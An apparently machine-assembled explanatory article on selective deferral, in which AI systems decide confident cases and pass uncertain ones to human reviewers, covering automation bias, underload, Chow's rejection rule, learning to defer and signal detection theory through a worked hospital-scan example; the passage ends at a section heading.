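# Selective deferral: AI systems that pass only uncertain cases to human reviewers

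## Why review of every AI decision can leave reviewers with too little to do

In selective deferral, an AI system decides the cases it is confident about, and a human reviewer decides the rest. Computer scientists have built many versions of the idea, and *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) lists biomedicine and the testing of vehicle designs among its uses. The simpler and more familiar alternative is for a person to review every decision the system makes.

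Lawmakers tend to favour human review of every decision, or something close to it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made without human involvement, fourteen require human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The European Union's data protection law is among the twenty. Canada goes further by requiring a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases.

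Green thinks much of this protection is illusory. If a law bars only decisions that are "solely" automated, any human involvement technically complies, so an agency has a reason to employ someone who approves every recommendation. He reads the evidence as showing that even people who try to review properly often follow wrong recommendations and reject right ones. He cites an exception, a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

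Reviewing every decision is also difficult when the AI is very accurate, because reviewers rarely find anything to correct. In a hypothetical hospital programme, an AI reads 10,000 scans for signs of cancer and gets 100 wrong. A radiologist who reviews every scan sees, on average, one AI error per 100 scans. If she agrees with the AI every time without opening an image, she is right 99 percent of the time. Her supervisor could not easily tell her from a careful colleague by comparing how often they agree with the AI, because the careful colleague also agrees on nearly every scan. The careful colleague also gets little back for the effort, since 99 checks in 100 find no error.

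### What happens to attention when errors are rare

Psychologists have studied this kind of work since 1943, when Norman Mackworth began investigating why British radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts how he imitated the task in a laboratory by having observers watch a clock hand move in regular steps and report occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

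It is less clear how far this decline occurs in hospitals. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss a critic who argues that it is largely a product of laboratory conditions, where someone else imposes the task and a miss has no consequences. They answer that drivers of automated cars and people on military surveillance show similar declines. But they also cite a study in which readers' ability to detect cancer in mammograms did not fall over time, which they connect with the high stakes. This finding is a problem for critics of universal review, since reading mammograms is close to the invented radiologist's job. However, the readers in that study were looking for cancer, not for the occasional error of a machine that is nearly always right.

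The general name for the trouble is underload, a level of demand so low that attention and performance fall. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, argue that automation often takes away work that operators could already manage, and that the resulting underload can do at least as much harm as overload. (What exactly causes the lapses is still in dispute.)

A radiologist with 10,000 scans to read has plenty to do, but little of it demands her judgment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents across organisations, describes how, when a system produces output faster than people can review it, repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which deals with the oversight of AI agents, described remaining active in an exchange with an AI without necessarily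 reasoning about its content. They also adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Confidence will usually be high in a system that is right 99 times in 100, so a reviewer can be short of time and still have little to think about.

Underload is easily confused with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's answer with too little independent scrutiny, even when the answer is wrong. Green, following earlier psychologists, distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. The radiologist commits an error of omission if she misses a tumour because the AI raised no alert, and an error of commission if she recalls a healthy patient because the AI flagged the scan, even though the image gives her good reason to doubt the flag. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments,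 found automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

Rare errors only partly explain such behaviour. According to the same review, complacency, the failure to keep checking an automated task, occurs when operators are busy with other tasks that compete for their attention. Green reports that London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, so they trusted a system that was often wrong. A remedy that only makes errors more frequent in the reviewer's queue might therefore leave much of the bias in place.

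The hope behind selective deferral rests on the idea that people perform worst when demand is very low or very high and best somewhere in between, so a graph of performance against demand looks like an upside-down U. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* gives the usual explanation, that moderate work keeps operators stimulated and focused, easy work bores them, and too much work overwhelms them. The curve goes back to Yerkes and Dodson's 1908 work and originally described arousal, not workload. Hemmerich and colleagues note that experiments on sustained attention have not always reproduced it. If the curve holds for reviewers of AI decisions, a queue with fewer and harder cases should raise demand from the low end and improve their performance.

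### The example with deferral

Suppose the hospital now lets its AI decide the clear cases alone. The AI gives each scan a confidence score, which ranks scans by how likely the AI's answer is to be right. In one common method, which Pesenti and colleagues describe, the score is the probability that the AI assigns to its most likely answer. The hospital sends the 1,000 scans with the lowest scores to the radiologist, and these contain 70 of the 100 errors. Suppose also that 200 of the 10,000 patients have cancer, and that the scans of 120 of them are among the 1,000 sent to the radiologist.

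| | All cases | Deferred queue | Automated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong AI answers | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong AI answers per 100 scans | 1 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Patients with cancer | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Base rate of cancer | 2% | 12% | 0.9% |

Coverage is the share of cases that the AI decides alone, here 90 percent. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases in a set that have the feature reviewers are looking for. It depends on the set, so the radiologist who used to see cancer in one scan in 50 now sees it in about one in eight.

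Two further measures separate the kinds of mistake. If the AI flags 160 of the 200 cancers and clears 9,740 of the 9,800 healthy patients, its sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) is 80 percent and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) is about 99.4 percent. The 40 missed cancers and 60 false alarms make up the 100 errors, so an AI with 99 percent accuracy can miss one cancer in five. A useless program that cleared every patient would still be 98 percent accurate. When someone describes a system as "nearly always right", much of its accuracy often comes from the base rate.

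The ranking also does not need to be perfect. The 70 errors are in the deferred queue because wrong answers tend to get low scores, and the other 30 scored too high to be deferred. Calibration is the separate matter of whether the AI is right 97 times in 100 when it gives a score of 0.97.

Pesenti and colleagues give the standard argument for such a split, which is that it lets experts concentrate on the items where their judgment matters most, lowering their cognitive load and improving the joint performance of person and machine. They go on to question part of this argument. Although the underload argument is that reviewers need more demand, the two are compatible if total work falls while each remaining case requires more thought. Much then depends on how the hospital uses the time it saves. It could give the radiologist ten times as long for each deferred scan, or it could keep the old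 pace and cut nine-tenths of her hours, in which case the harder scans would get no more attention than the easy ones did.

Even in the deferred queue, a radiologist who sees the AI's provisional answer and always accepts it is right 93 percent of the time. Seven errors per 100 cases is far more than one, but it is still a small number, and these figures don't show whether it is enough to keep her checking carefully.

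The arithmetic does support one argument for deferral that doesn't depend on attention. Reviewers overturn right answers as well as wrong ones, so reading the other 9,000 scans introduces errors as well as taking time. Suppose the radiologist would catch 18 of the 30 errors in those scans. If she also wrongly overturned one in 500 of the 8,970 right answers, she would add about 18 new errors and cancel the gain. Green's evidence makes such mistakes plausible, although much of it comes from courts and police forces whose algorithms were far less accurate than this one. This calculation also treats all errors as equal, which no hospital would. If most of her catches were cancers and most of her mistakes were needless recalls, the hospital might well want her to keep reading those scans.

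### Designs that resemble selective deferral

Researchers use the terms "deferral" and "selective prediction" for arrangements that differ in who makes the decision. In selective deferral as described so far, when the AI is confident, its answer is final and no reviewer sees it.

In another design, the AI withholds its advice when that advice may be wrong, but a person still decides every case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for simulated hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The AI estimated how likely each of three causes was. For some patients, it replaced some of these estimates with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Jabbour and colleagues call this selective prediction. Pesenti and colleagues use the same term for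 a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a person and leaves the rest to the machine, which is the more common meaning below.

If the invented hospital withheld AI advice on its 1,000 least certain scans but had the radiologist review all 10,000, she would see advice on 9,000 scans, and it would be wrong on 30 of them, or 1 in 300. Agreeing with that advice would be right even more often than under ordinary review, but she would still have a chance to catch the 30 errors. An experiment of this kind can therefore show how people behave when an AI gives no advice, but it cannot measure the harm from unchecked decisions, because a person reviews every case.

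A hospital could also use the scores only to reorder the queue. The radiologist would still read all 10,000 scans, starting with those the AI was least certain about, so the workload would stay the same. The first 1,000 scans would contain 70 errors, and the rest would contain one in every 300. Reordering becomes selective deferral if the radiologist can't finish the queue in a working day and the hospital accepts the AI's answers for the unread scans.

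The 30 errors go unchecked only when the AI's answer is final, and the hospital accepts this in the hope that the radiologist will judge the deferred scans better. It remains to be asked whether she does judge those 1,000 scans better than she would have if they were scattered among 10,000, and what happens to the 30 patients whose scans the AI confidently misread.

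## How a system decides which cases to pass to a person

The hospital in the example deferred the 1,000 scans with the lowest confidence scores. It could have deferred 500 or 3,000 instead, and ranked the scans by something other than the AI's confidence. The mathematical literature on both choices goes back to the 1950s, and most of it starts from a single rule.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could either identify a character or reject it, and a person usually had to read the rejected characters. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. He returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

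Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a deferral has a loss of c. For a given case, let p be the probability of the most likely class. If the AI answers, it should give that class, because any other answer would be wrong more often, and its expected loss is then 1 − p. If it defers, the loss is c. So it should defer when 1 − p is greater than c, or equivalently when p is below 1 − c.

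Suppose that in the invented hospital, one error is as bad as 50 reviews. If an error counts as a loss of 1, then c, the loss from a review, is 0.02, and the AI should defer any scan whose highest class probability is below 0.98. One scan gets a probability of 0.97 for "no cancer" and 0.03 for "cancer". Clearing this patient automatically has an expected loss of 0.03, which is more than the 0.02 for asking the radiologist, so the AI defers the scan. Another scan gets 0.995 for "no cancer". Clearing this patient automatically has an expected loss of only 0.005, so the AI does so without a review.

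If this threshold happens to produce the split in the earlier table, the hospital pays 30 for the errors among the automated cases and 20 for the 1,000 reviews, or 50 in all. By the same accounting, full automation would cost 100 and reviewing every scan would cost 200. (With only two classes, the highest probability never falls below 0.5, so if a review costs half as much as an error, no case is worth deferring.)

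The simple version treats a missed cancer and a needless recall as equally bad. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives a general version, in which the AI picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and defers if that loss is higher than the loss from deferring. Suppose a needless recall has a loss of 1, a missed cancer has a loss of 20, and a review has a loss of 0.5. For a scan with probability q of cancer, the expected loss is 20q if the patient is cleared and 1 − q if she is recalled. Both are above 0.5 when q is between 0.025 and 0.5, so the hospital should defer scans in that range.

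Weighing errors by the harm they do changes which scans the system treats as uncertain. A scan with a 3 percent chance of cancer goes to the radiologist. If the chance is 60 percent, the AI recalls the patient without consulting the radiologist, because a needless recall does much less harm than a missed cancer. If the hospital instead ranked the two scans by highest class probability, they would score 0.97 and 0.60, and the first would wrongly look safe to leave to the AI.

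### Choosing an error rate or a workload

An operator can set an acceptable error rate for the cases that the system decides, and the system then decides as many cases as it can within that limit and passes the rest to a person. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call the error rate on the decided cases the selective risk. They favour this method over one that requires explicit costs, which can be hard to set. Few hospitals could say what a review costs relative to a missed tumour, and Geifman and El-Yaniv raise the same difficulty about self-driving cars, where someone would have to assign a cost to the autopilot giving up control.

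A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among automated cases against coverage. In the hospital example, the error rate is 1 percent at 100 percent coverage and 0.33 percent at 90 percent coverage. A good confidence score makes the curve drop steeply as coverage falls from 100 percent. If the scores were random, the curve would stay flat at 1 percent, because the automated cases would be a random sample of all cases.

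An operator can therefore start from any of three numbers: a penalty for each deferral, a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of policy, in which the system defers every case whose expected loss is above some threshold and may have to choose at random among cases exactly at the threshold. (*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow's 1957 paper with solving the problem for both a fixed penalty and a cap on the share of deferrals.) Choosing a workload also implicitly sets a penalty for each deferral. If the radiologist has time for 1,000 scans and the last one to qualify for review has a confidence score of 0.98, the hospital is acting as though one error were as bad as 50 reviews.

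The confidence score has to meet different requirements depending on how the deferral rule is set. If each deferral carries a fixed penalty, the score has to be calibrated, because the AI compares that penalty with 1 − p, its estimated chance of being wrong. A system that overstates p will defer too few cases. If the coverage, or share of cases the AI decides itself, is fixed instead, the score only has to rank cases correctly. This suits neural networks, whose scores look like probabilities but aren't always calibrated. Geifman and El-Yaniv make this point in defence of the simplest score, the network's highest output after scaling. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a system that used this score to decide 60 percent of the images was wrong on 10 percent of those it decided. A more elaborate score, based on running the network repeatedly with parts of it randomly switched off,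 gave an error rate of more than 20 percent at the same coverage.

One method for choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate starts with a trained network, a confidence score and a separate set of labelled cases. It sorts these cases by score, tries a threshold in the middle of the list and counts the errors among the cases above it. Because the count may be low by chance, the method computes an upper bound on the true error rate, which is the rate at which so few errors would occur only with a small, chosen probability. If the bound is below the target, the method lowers the threshold so that the system can decide more cases, and if it is above, the method raises the threshold. Each try halves the part of the list left to search, so a search through 5,000 cases takes 13 tries. Any of these tries could produce a bound that is too low by chance, so the method divides the permitted probability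 of failure by 13.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that was right 93.5 percent of the time. They set a maximum error rate of 1 percent and allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the guarantee would fail. The system classified 78.6 percent of the test images and got 0.92 percent of those wrong. With a maximum error rate of 5 percent, it classified 96 percent of the images.

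Certifying a very low error rate takes many labelled cases. Suppose the hospital wants to be 95 percent sure that the AI errs on fewer than one automated scan in 200. Even for a single threshold chosen in advance, it would need about 600 labelled scans above the threshold with no AI errors. Since the AI is wrong on about one in 300 of these scans, 600 scans would contain two errors on average, so the hospital would need several thousand. The guarantee is also an average over all automated cases, so the error rate could be 0.5 percent overall but much higher among, say, younger patients.

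The proof assumes that the labelled cases and future cases are independent draws from the same population. A new scanner or a different mix of referrals breaks that assumption. The AI's confidence scores may then stay high while its accuracy falls, so it makes more confident errors.

### When the reviewer is no better than the AI

In Geifman and El-Yaniv's formulation, the system answers "don't know", but the formulation does not cover what happens next. In their example, a car alerts its driver, who is "hopefully not sleeping at that time", to take over. Chow's rule also leaves out the quality of the reviewer's decision, since it assigns the same penalty c to every deferral.

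The total of 50 calculated above is therefore too low unless the radiologist makes no errors. If she gets 50 of the 1,000 deferred scans wrong, the total is 100, and the hospital has gained nothing over full automation. Her error rate on those scans would be 5 percent, compared with 7 percent for the AI, so she could be more accurate than the AI on the cases she receives and still not justify the cost of her time.

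A deferral rule should account for the reviewer's errors as well as the AI's. For a given case, let a be the AI's probability of error, h the reviewer's, and c the added loss from using the reviewer's time, on a scale where an error counts as 1. The expected loss is a if the AI decides and h + c if the reviewer does, so the AI should defer when a is greater than h + c. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) give this rule for any measure of loss. They also point out that removing the reviewer's loss from the objective reduces the problem to Chow's, in which the AI defers when a is greater than c.

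For the same c, the comparison rule never passes more cases to the reviewer than Chow's rule does, because any case with a greater than h + c also has a greater than c. If the reviewer were equally likely to err on every case, the comparison rule would be Chow's rule with a threshold of c + h instead of c. The comparison rule is therefore worth the trouble only where reviewers are better at some cases than at others.

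That is a reasonable thing to expect of radiologists. Consider four scans, again with c at 0.02:

| Scan | AI's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance of being right | Chow's rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: badly blurred image | 0.70 | 0.70 | Defer | AI decides |
| B: unusually dense tissue | 0.80 | 0.85 | Defer | Defer |
| C: scar from an old operation | 0.90 | 0.99 | Defer | Defer |
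| D: clear image | 0.995 | 0.99 | AI decides | AI decides |

The radiologist does well on scan C because she can read the patient's surgical record, which the AI isn't given. On scan A, she can't make out any more than the AI can.

If she has time for only one of the four scans, she gets A if they are ranked by confidence. Her review of A doesn't reduce the expected number of errors over the four scans, which stays at 0.605, the same as with full automation. If the scans are ranked by the difference between the two chances, she gets C, and the expected number of errors falls to 0.515.

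The better answer is still uncomfortable because it lets the AI decide alone on a scan it has a 30 percent chance of getting wrong, on the ground that nobody else would do better. A hospital would more likely call the patient back for a sharper image. A real system would need that option, which neither rule includes.

### Learning where the reviewer is better

Learning to defer means training a system to pass on a case when a person is likely to handle it better than the system would. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea to Madras and colleagues, who in 2018 criticised rejection rules for ignoring how well the person performs and included human error in the loss that the system minimises in training.

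Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, compared an algorithm's errors with doctors' errors in detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye. The doctors erred on roughly 5.5 percent of cases and the algorithm on 4 percent. The algorithm made no errors on about 40 percent of the photographs, but its error rate was far above its average on a small set of others. Raghu and colleagues trained separate models to predict the algorithm's error and the doctors' error on each photograph, then ranked the photographs by the difference. The best division of the photographs between the doctors and the algorithm reduced the error rate to about 3.5 percent, lower than if the algorithm had handled every case.

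Better sorting was only one source of that gain. Automating some of the cases freed doctors' time, which Raghu and colleagues reassigned by having more doctors judge each remaining photograph. They calculated the effect from existing grades that several doctors had given each image independently, and nobody in the study worked through a queue of deferred cases.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) criticize the approach because it trains the AI first, as if it would decide every case, and accounts for the reviewer only afterwards. They describe an artificial problem with two groups of cases, in which the expert is perfect on the larger group and the AI can only use straight lines to separate the classes. An AI trained on all the cases settles on a compromise that separates the classes poorly in both groups. If it trains together with the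 deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one.

To train both parts together, the system needs a single measure of how well the team is doing. Let r be 1 if the system defers a case and 0 if it does not. The joint loss on the case is then:

(1 − r) × (1 if the AI is wrong, otherwise 0) + r × (1 if the reviewer is wrong, otherwise 0) + r × c

The system should minimize the average of this quantity. Mozannar and Sontag mainly set the review cost c to zero and note that it is easy to add. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems in which people and AI share decisions, uses much the same formula to state the general problem.

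A neural network cannot be trained to minimise this loss directly. Training adjusts each parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, which works only if the loss changes gradually as the parameters change. This loss jumps when a decision flips, but a tiny change in a parameter usually leaves every answer and every deferral the same. The loss then stays flat, with no slope to indicate which way to adjust the parameter.

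The standard remedy is a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more class in theirs. For the cancer scans, the network would have three outputs, for "cancer", "no cancer" and "defer", which it converts into positive shares that add up to 1. For each training case, the loss is the negative logarithm of the share on the correct class. If the expert answered the case correctly, the loss also includes the negative logarithm of the share on "defer". Training therefore pushes the network towards the right answer on every case, and also towards deferral on the cases that the expert got right.

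Over many similar cases, training favours the option that is right most often. Suppose "no cancer" is correct for 90 percent of scans of a certain kind, and the expert is right on 95 percent of them. The surrogate loss is lowest when the shares for "no cancer", "cancer" and "defer" are 0.90, 0.10 and 0.95, each divided by their sum of 1.95, or about 0.46, 0.05 and 0.49. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system defers, as the comparison rule requires when reviews are free. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, in general, minimising the surrogate loss gives the same decisions as minimising the joint loss, given enough data and a flexible enough network. Statisticians call such a surrogate consistent. According to Mozannar and Sontag, the loss used by Madras and colleagues is not consistent.

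Alves and colleagues report a later criticism by Verma and Nalisnick that the surrogate gives poorly calibrated estimates of how often the expert is right. The estimate is the share that the trained network puts on "defer" divided by the remainder, so a share of 0.487 gives 0.487 divided by 0.513, or about 0.95. But an imperfectly trained network can put a share of 0.6 on "defer", which would give the expert an impossible accuracy of 150 percent.

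Alves and colleagues also object to joint training itself. An AI that has learned to leave a group of cases to people will be bad at those cases, but will have to decide them anyway when no one is available. For the hospital, this objection seems stronger than the argument for joint training. Mozannar and Sontag's artificial problem favours joint training because the expert takes a group that makes up more than half of all cases, with no penalty for deferring. Under selective deferral with 90 percent coverage, the AI has to be good at nearly all cases, so it can leave far fewer to people.

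All these methods require data on how reviewers perform on particular kinds of case, and such data are scarce. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, observe that standard training queries every expert on every training case, which defeats the purpose of a system meant to save experts' time. Their method chooses which expert to query on which case, and it matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40 percent of the queries.

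Researchers more often simulate the experts. Mozannar and Sontag used some human labels for photographs, but their chest X-ray experts were synthetic. Alves and colleagues describe another of Mozannar and Sontag's simulated experts, which labels some of the ten CIFAR-10 categories perfectly and guesses at random on the rest. Real radiologists' mistakes don't follow such a neat pattern, so this expert's weaknesses are much easier for a system to learn.

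### When reviewers have limited time

So far the price c has represented the reviewer's time, but it does so poorly because it doesn't reflect who is working today or how many cases are already waiting.

DeCCaF, a system by Alves and colleagues, divides cases among a team of fraud analysts. Ordinary learning to defer sends every case to one analyst if that analyst is better than the AI and all the other analysts. DeCCaF uses one model to estimate the probability of fraud and another to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right on each case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once. It looks for the lowest weighted total of errors, with separate weights for missed frauds and false alarms, while keeping each analyst within their own case limit. Operators can set these limits on the day without retraining the models.

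Assigning a whole batch of cases together can produce more right answers than assigning each case as it arrives. Suppose a senior and a junior radiologist can each take one scan. The senior has a 0.99 chance of being right on the first scan and 0.98 on the second, while the junior has a 0.90 chance on the first and 0.70 on the second. If the hospital assigns each scan as it arrives to the best person available, the senior takes the first and the junior takes the second, for an expected 1.69 right answers. If the junior takes the first scan and the senior takes the second, the expected number rises to 1.88.

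DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent across a series of fraud-detection scenarios with nine synthetic analysts. Alves and colleagues made the analysts' errors depend on the features of each case, which is an improvement on simulating experts who are perfect in some categories and guess in others. But the result still measures how well the system learned a pattern of errors that its designers wrote.

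Content moderation systems also have to deal with delays in human review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023, when it had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. The AI keeps or removes each post immediately, and a reviewer may correct the decision later. A harmful post that the AI keeps continues to do harm until then. They describe the existing practice as setting two fixed thresholds for a post's expected harmfulness. The platform removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps posts below the lower one, and sends those in between for review.

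One objection to reviewing only posts whose expected harm falls between two thresholds is that expected harm is the wrong quantity to use. Suppose one type of post is equally likely to be slightly harmful (+0.1) or slightly valuable (−0.1). Its expected harm is zero, so the platform sends it to a reviewer, even though the expected loss without review is only 0.05. Suppose another type is seriously harmful (+1) 80% of the time and very valuable (−1) the other 20%. Its expected harm is 0.6, well above the upper threshold, so the platform removes it without review, at an expected loss of 0.2. Reviewing a post of the second type would prevent four times as much expected loss.

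The other complaint is that the thresholds are fixed while the number of posts and the number of reviewers on duty change. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm minimises the combined loss from unreviewed posts and delay. It sends a post for review if the expected reduction in loss, over the time the post will stay in view, exceeds a penalty that grows with the number of similar posts already waiting. In their analysis, letting the AI decide everything or sending everything to reviewers leaves a shortfall from the best achievable result that can grow in proportion to how long posts stay in view. With their algorithm, the shortfall grows only with the square root of that time.

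Lykouris and Weng also notice that the AI learns from reviewers' decisions, but reviewers see only the posts it defers. The other methods mostly leave this out. If the AI wrongly treats a type of post as harmless, no post of that type reaches a reviewer and nothing corrects the mistake. Lykouris and Weng therefore reserve one place in the queue for posts that are worth reviewing mainly for what the AI can learn from them. They tested their method in numerical simulations, and they assume that reviewers always see a post's true harm.

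*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) addresses the same concerns for large language models. In one version of the set-up, the model answers each question several times, and its confidence is the number of answers that agree. Each wrong answer, each review and each round that a question spends in the experts' queue carries a penalty, and the system minimises the total.

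The best policy is Chow's rule with a threshold that changes with the queue. The system defers a question when the model's accuracy at that level of confidence is below 1 − M, where M is the total penalty for one more deferral, including the delay it causes to other questions, and an error has a penalty of 1. Suppose that a review has a penalty of 0.02, each waiting question adds 0.002 per round, and the experts finish a question in half of all rounds. If no more questions are going to arrive, the threshold is about 0.98 with an empty queue and about 0.90 with 19 questions waiting. A question on which the model is right 95 percent of the time would therefore go to an expert if the queue were empty, but would get the model's own answer if 19 questions were waiting. This is efficient, but it raises the rate of unreviewed errors whenever the experts are busy, and an operator would have to be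 willing to defend that.

The system starts with no data on how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, and it gets that data only from the questions it defers. A few lucky answers early on could make some level look safe, and the system would then never check that level again. Saketos and colleagues guard against this by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of accuracy, which rises as expert answers come in. They tested the method with Qwen models, a family of language models, on sets of mathematics and medical questions. Taking the queue into account was essential for keeping costs down when the experts couldn't keep up with the questions, but it brought no benefit when they could. The experts were simulated and always right, so the calculation omits the reviewer's error h, which learning to defer had included.

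### The reviewer as a constant

Nearly all of these methods, whether they treat reviewers as perfect or fallible, assume that a reviewer's accuracy on a case depends only on that case and not on the rest of the queue. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, describe the standard form, in which each expert is a fixed function that turns a case into an answer and only the routing is learned. In this form, a radiologist who would read a scan correctly among 10,000 others would also read it correctly among the 1,000 hardest. Montreuil and colleagues relax the standard form by letting the system choose what extra information an expert receives. In Raghu and colleagues' method, doctors' error rate can fall as more effort goes into each photograph, and some newer algorithms allow for fatigue.

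If we assume that a radiologist reads a given scan equally well whatever other scans are in her queue, a hospital can estimate her accuracy from old records, compare it with the AI's case by case, and change the threshold without measuring her again. If this assumption is false, changing the threshold also changes her accuracy. The old records come from the full set of scans, but the hospital would be using them to predict her performance on a queue in which cancer is six times as common. Experiments on how base rates affect readers' judgments give reason to doubt this prediction.

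The assumption that the radiologist's accuracy on each scan is independent of the rest of the queue also conflicts with the main reason for selective deferral, which is to reduce underload. If the assumption were true, she would be just as reliable reading all 10,000 scans, and there would be no underload. A hospital can use these algorithms to show that it is sending her the right scans, given her measured accuracy, but not that a different queue makes her more attentive, because the algorithms treat her attention as fixed.

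## How a higher share of hard cases changes reviewers' judgments

In the invented hospital, cancer is six times as common in the deferred queue as in the full set of scans. Pesenti and colleagues found a similar increase when they ran three deferral methods on real chest X-rays. The network judged whether each image showed pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the rarer class made up 3.21 percent of its training images. At 90 percent coverage, a method that ignored class would have deferred about 10 percent of the images in the rarer class. A later version of Mozannar and Sontag's joint training deferred 38.1 percent of them, Raghu and colleagues' comparison of predicted errors deferred 46 percent, and Geifman and El-Yaniv's confidence threshold deferred 48.3 percent. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, the rarer class would have made up 3 percent of all cases but between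 12 and 16 percent of the queue.

A network tends to be less confident about kinds of cases that were rare in its training data. Pesenti and colleagues tested this by removing training examples of one class from other datasets. In a set of galaxy photographs, that class's share of the deferred cases rose from about half to about 90 percent under two of the methods, and to 67 percent under Raghu and colleagues' method. So the mix of cases that reaches the reviewer depends partly on the training data and partly on how common the disease is.

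The effect on reviewers also depends on the deferral rule. Under the rule described earlier that weights errors unequally, the AI recalls a patient with a 60 percent chance of cancer without consulting a radiologist. So the AI handles the obvious cancers as well as the obviously healthy patients, and the radiologist gets the ambiguous scans from patients with and without cancer. Cancer is more common among the scans she reads, and each scan is harder to judge. These changes can have opposite effects on her performance.

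### Why the base rate should move a reviewer's threshold

Signal detection theory uses one number for how well a reader can tell cancers from healthy scans and another for how much evidence she needs before she calls something a cancer.

Let x be how suspicious a scan looks to the radiologist. Suppose that among healthy patients, x follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among patients with cancer, the curve has the same shape, but its mean is d′ ("d-prime") higher. She can't tell the groups apart if d′ is 0. At a d′ of 2, the curves still overlap, but most cancers look more suspicious than most healthy scans. She recalls every patient whose x is above her threshold. The share of cancers above it is her hit rate, or sensitivity, and the share of healthy patients above it is her false-alarm rate, or one minus her specificity.

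Let p be the base rate. If a missed cancer and a needless recall are equally bad, she should recall a patient when cancer is more likely than not, which means when

p × (height of the cancer curve at x) > (1 − p) × (height of the healthy curve at x)

The height of the cancer curve divided by the height of the healthy curve is e^(d′x − d′²/2). Dividing both sides by p and by the height of the healthy curve, and then taking logarithms, gives

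d′x − d′²/2 > ln((1 − p)/p)

and therefore

x > d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

With d′ = 2 and a base rate of 1 percent, (1 − p)/p is 99, its natural logarithm is 4.60, and the best threshold is 1 + 4.60/2 = 3.30. Only 0.05 percent of healthy patients score that high. The threshold is 1.30 standard deviations above the cancer mean of 2, so about 10 percent of cancers exceed it. At a base rate of 10 percent, (1 − p)/p is 9, its logarithm is 2.20, and the threshold drops to 2.10. About 46 percent of cancers and 1.8 percent of healthy patients then exceed it.

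| Base rate | Best threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 2% (all the hospital's scans) | 2.95 | 17% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 12% (the deferred queue) | 2.00 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |

The reader in this table distinguishes cancers from healthy scans equally well in every row. She finds far more cancers at the higher base rates only because she demands less evidence before calling a scan cancerous.

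Moving the threshold still reduces her total errors. If she read the 1,000 deferred scans with the threshold suited to the full set, she would miss about 99 of the 120 cancers and recall one or two healthy patients, for about 101 errors. With the threshold suited to the deferred scans, she would miss 60 cancers and recall 20 healthy patients, for about 80 errors.

These hit rates are very low because the calculation treats a missed cancer as no worse than a needless recall. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad, as in the earlier example, (1 − p)/p must be divided by 20 before the logarithm is taken. Going from all scans to the deferred queue then raises the best hit rate from 71 to 93 percent and the false-alarm rate from 7 to 31 percent.

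All of this assumes that the deferred scans are no harder than the rest, which is unlikely, since people tend to do badly on the images that an AI gets wrong. If d′ falls to 1 in the queue, the base rate is 12 percent, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold is 2.49, and the radiologist finds only 7 percent of the cancers. With a base rate of 2 percent and d′ at 2, she would find 17 percent using the best threshold for those conditions, even though cancer is six times as common in the queue.

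### What people do when targets are rare

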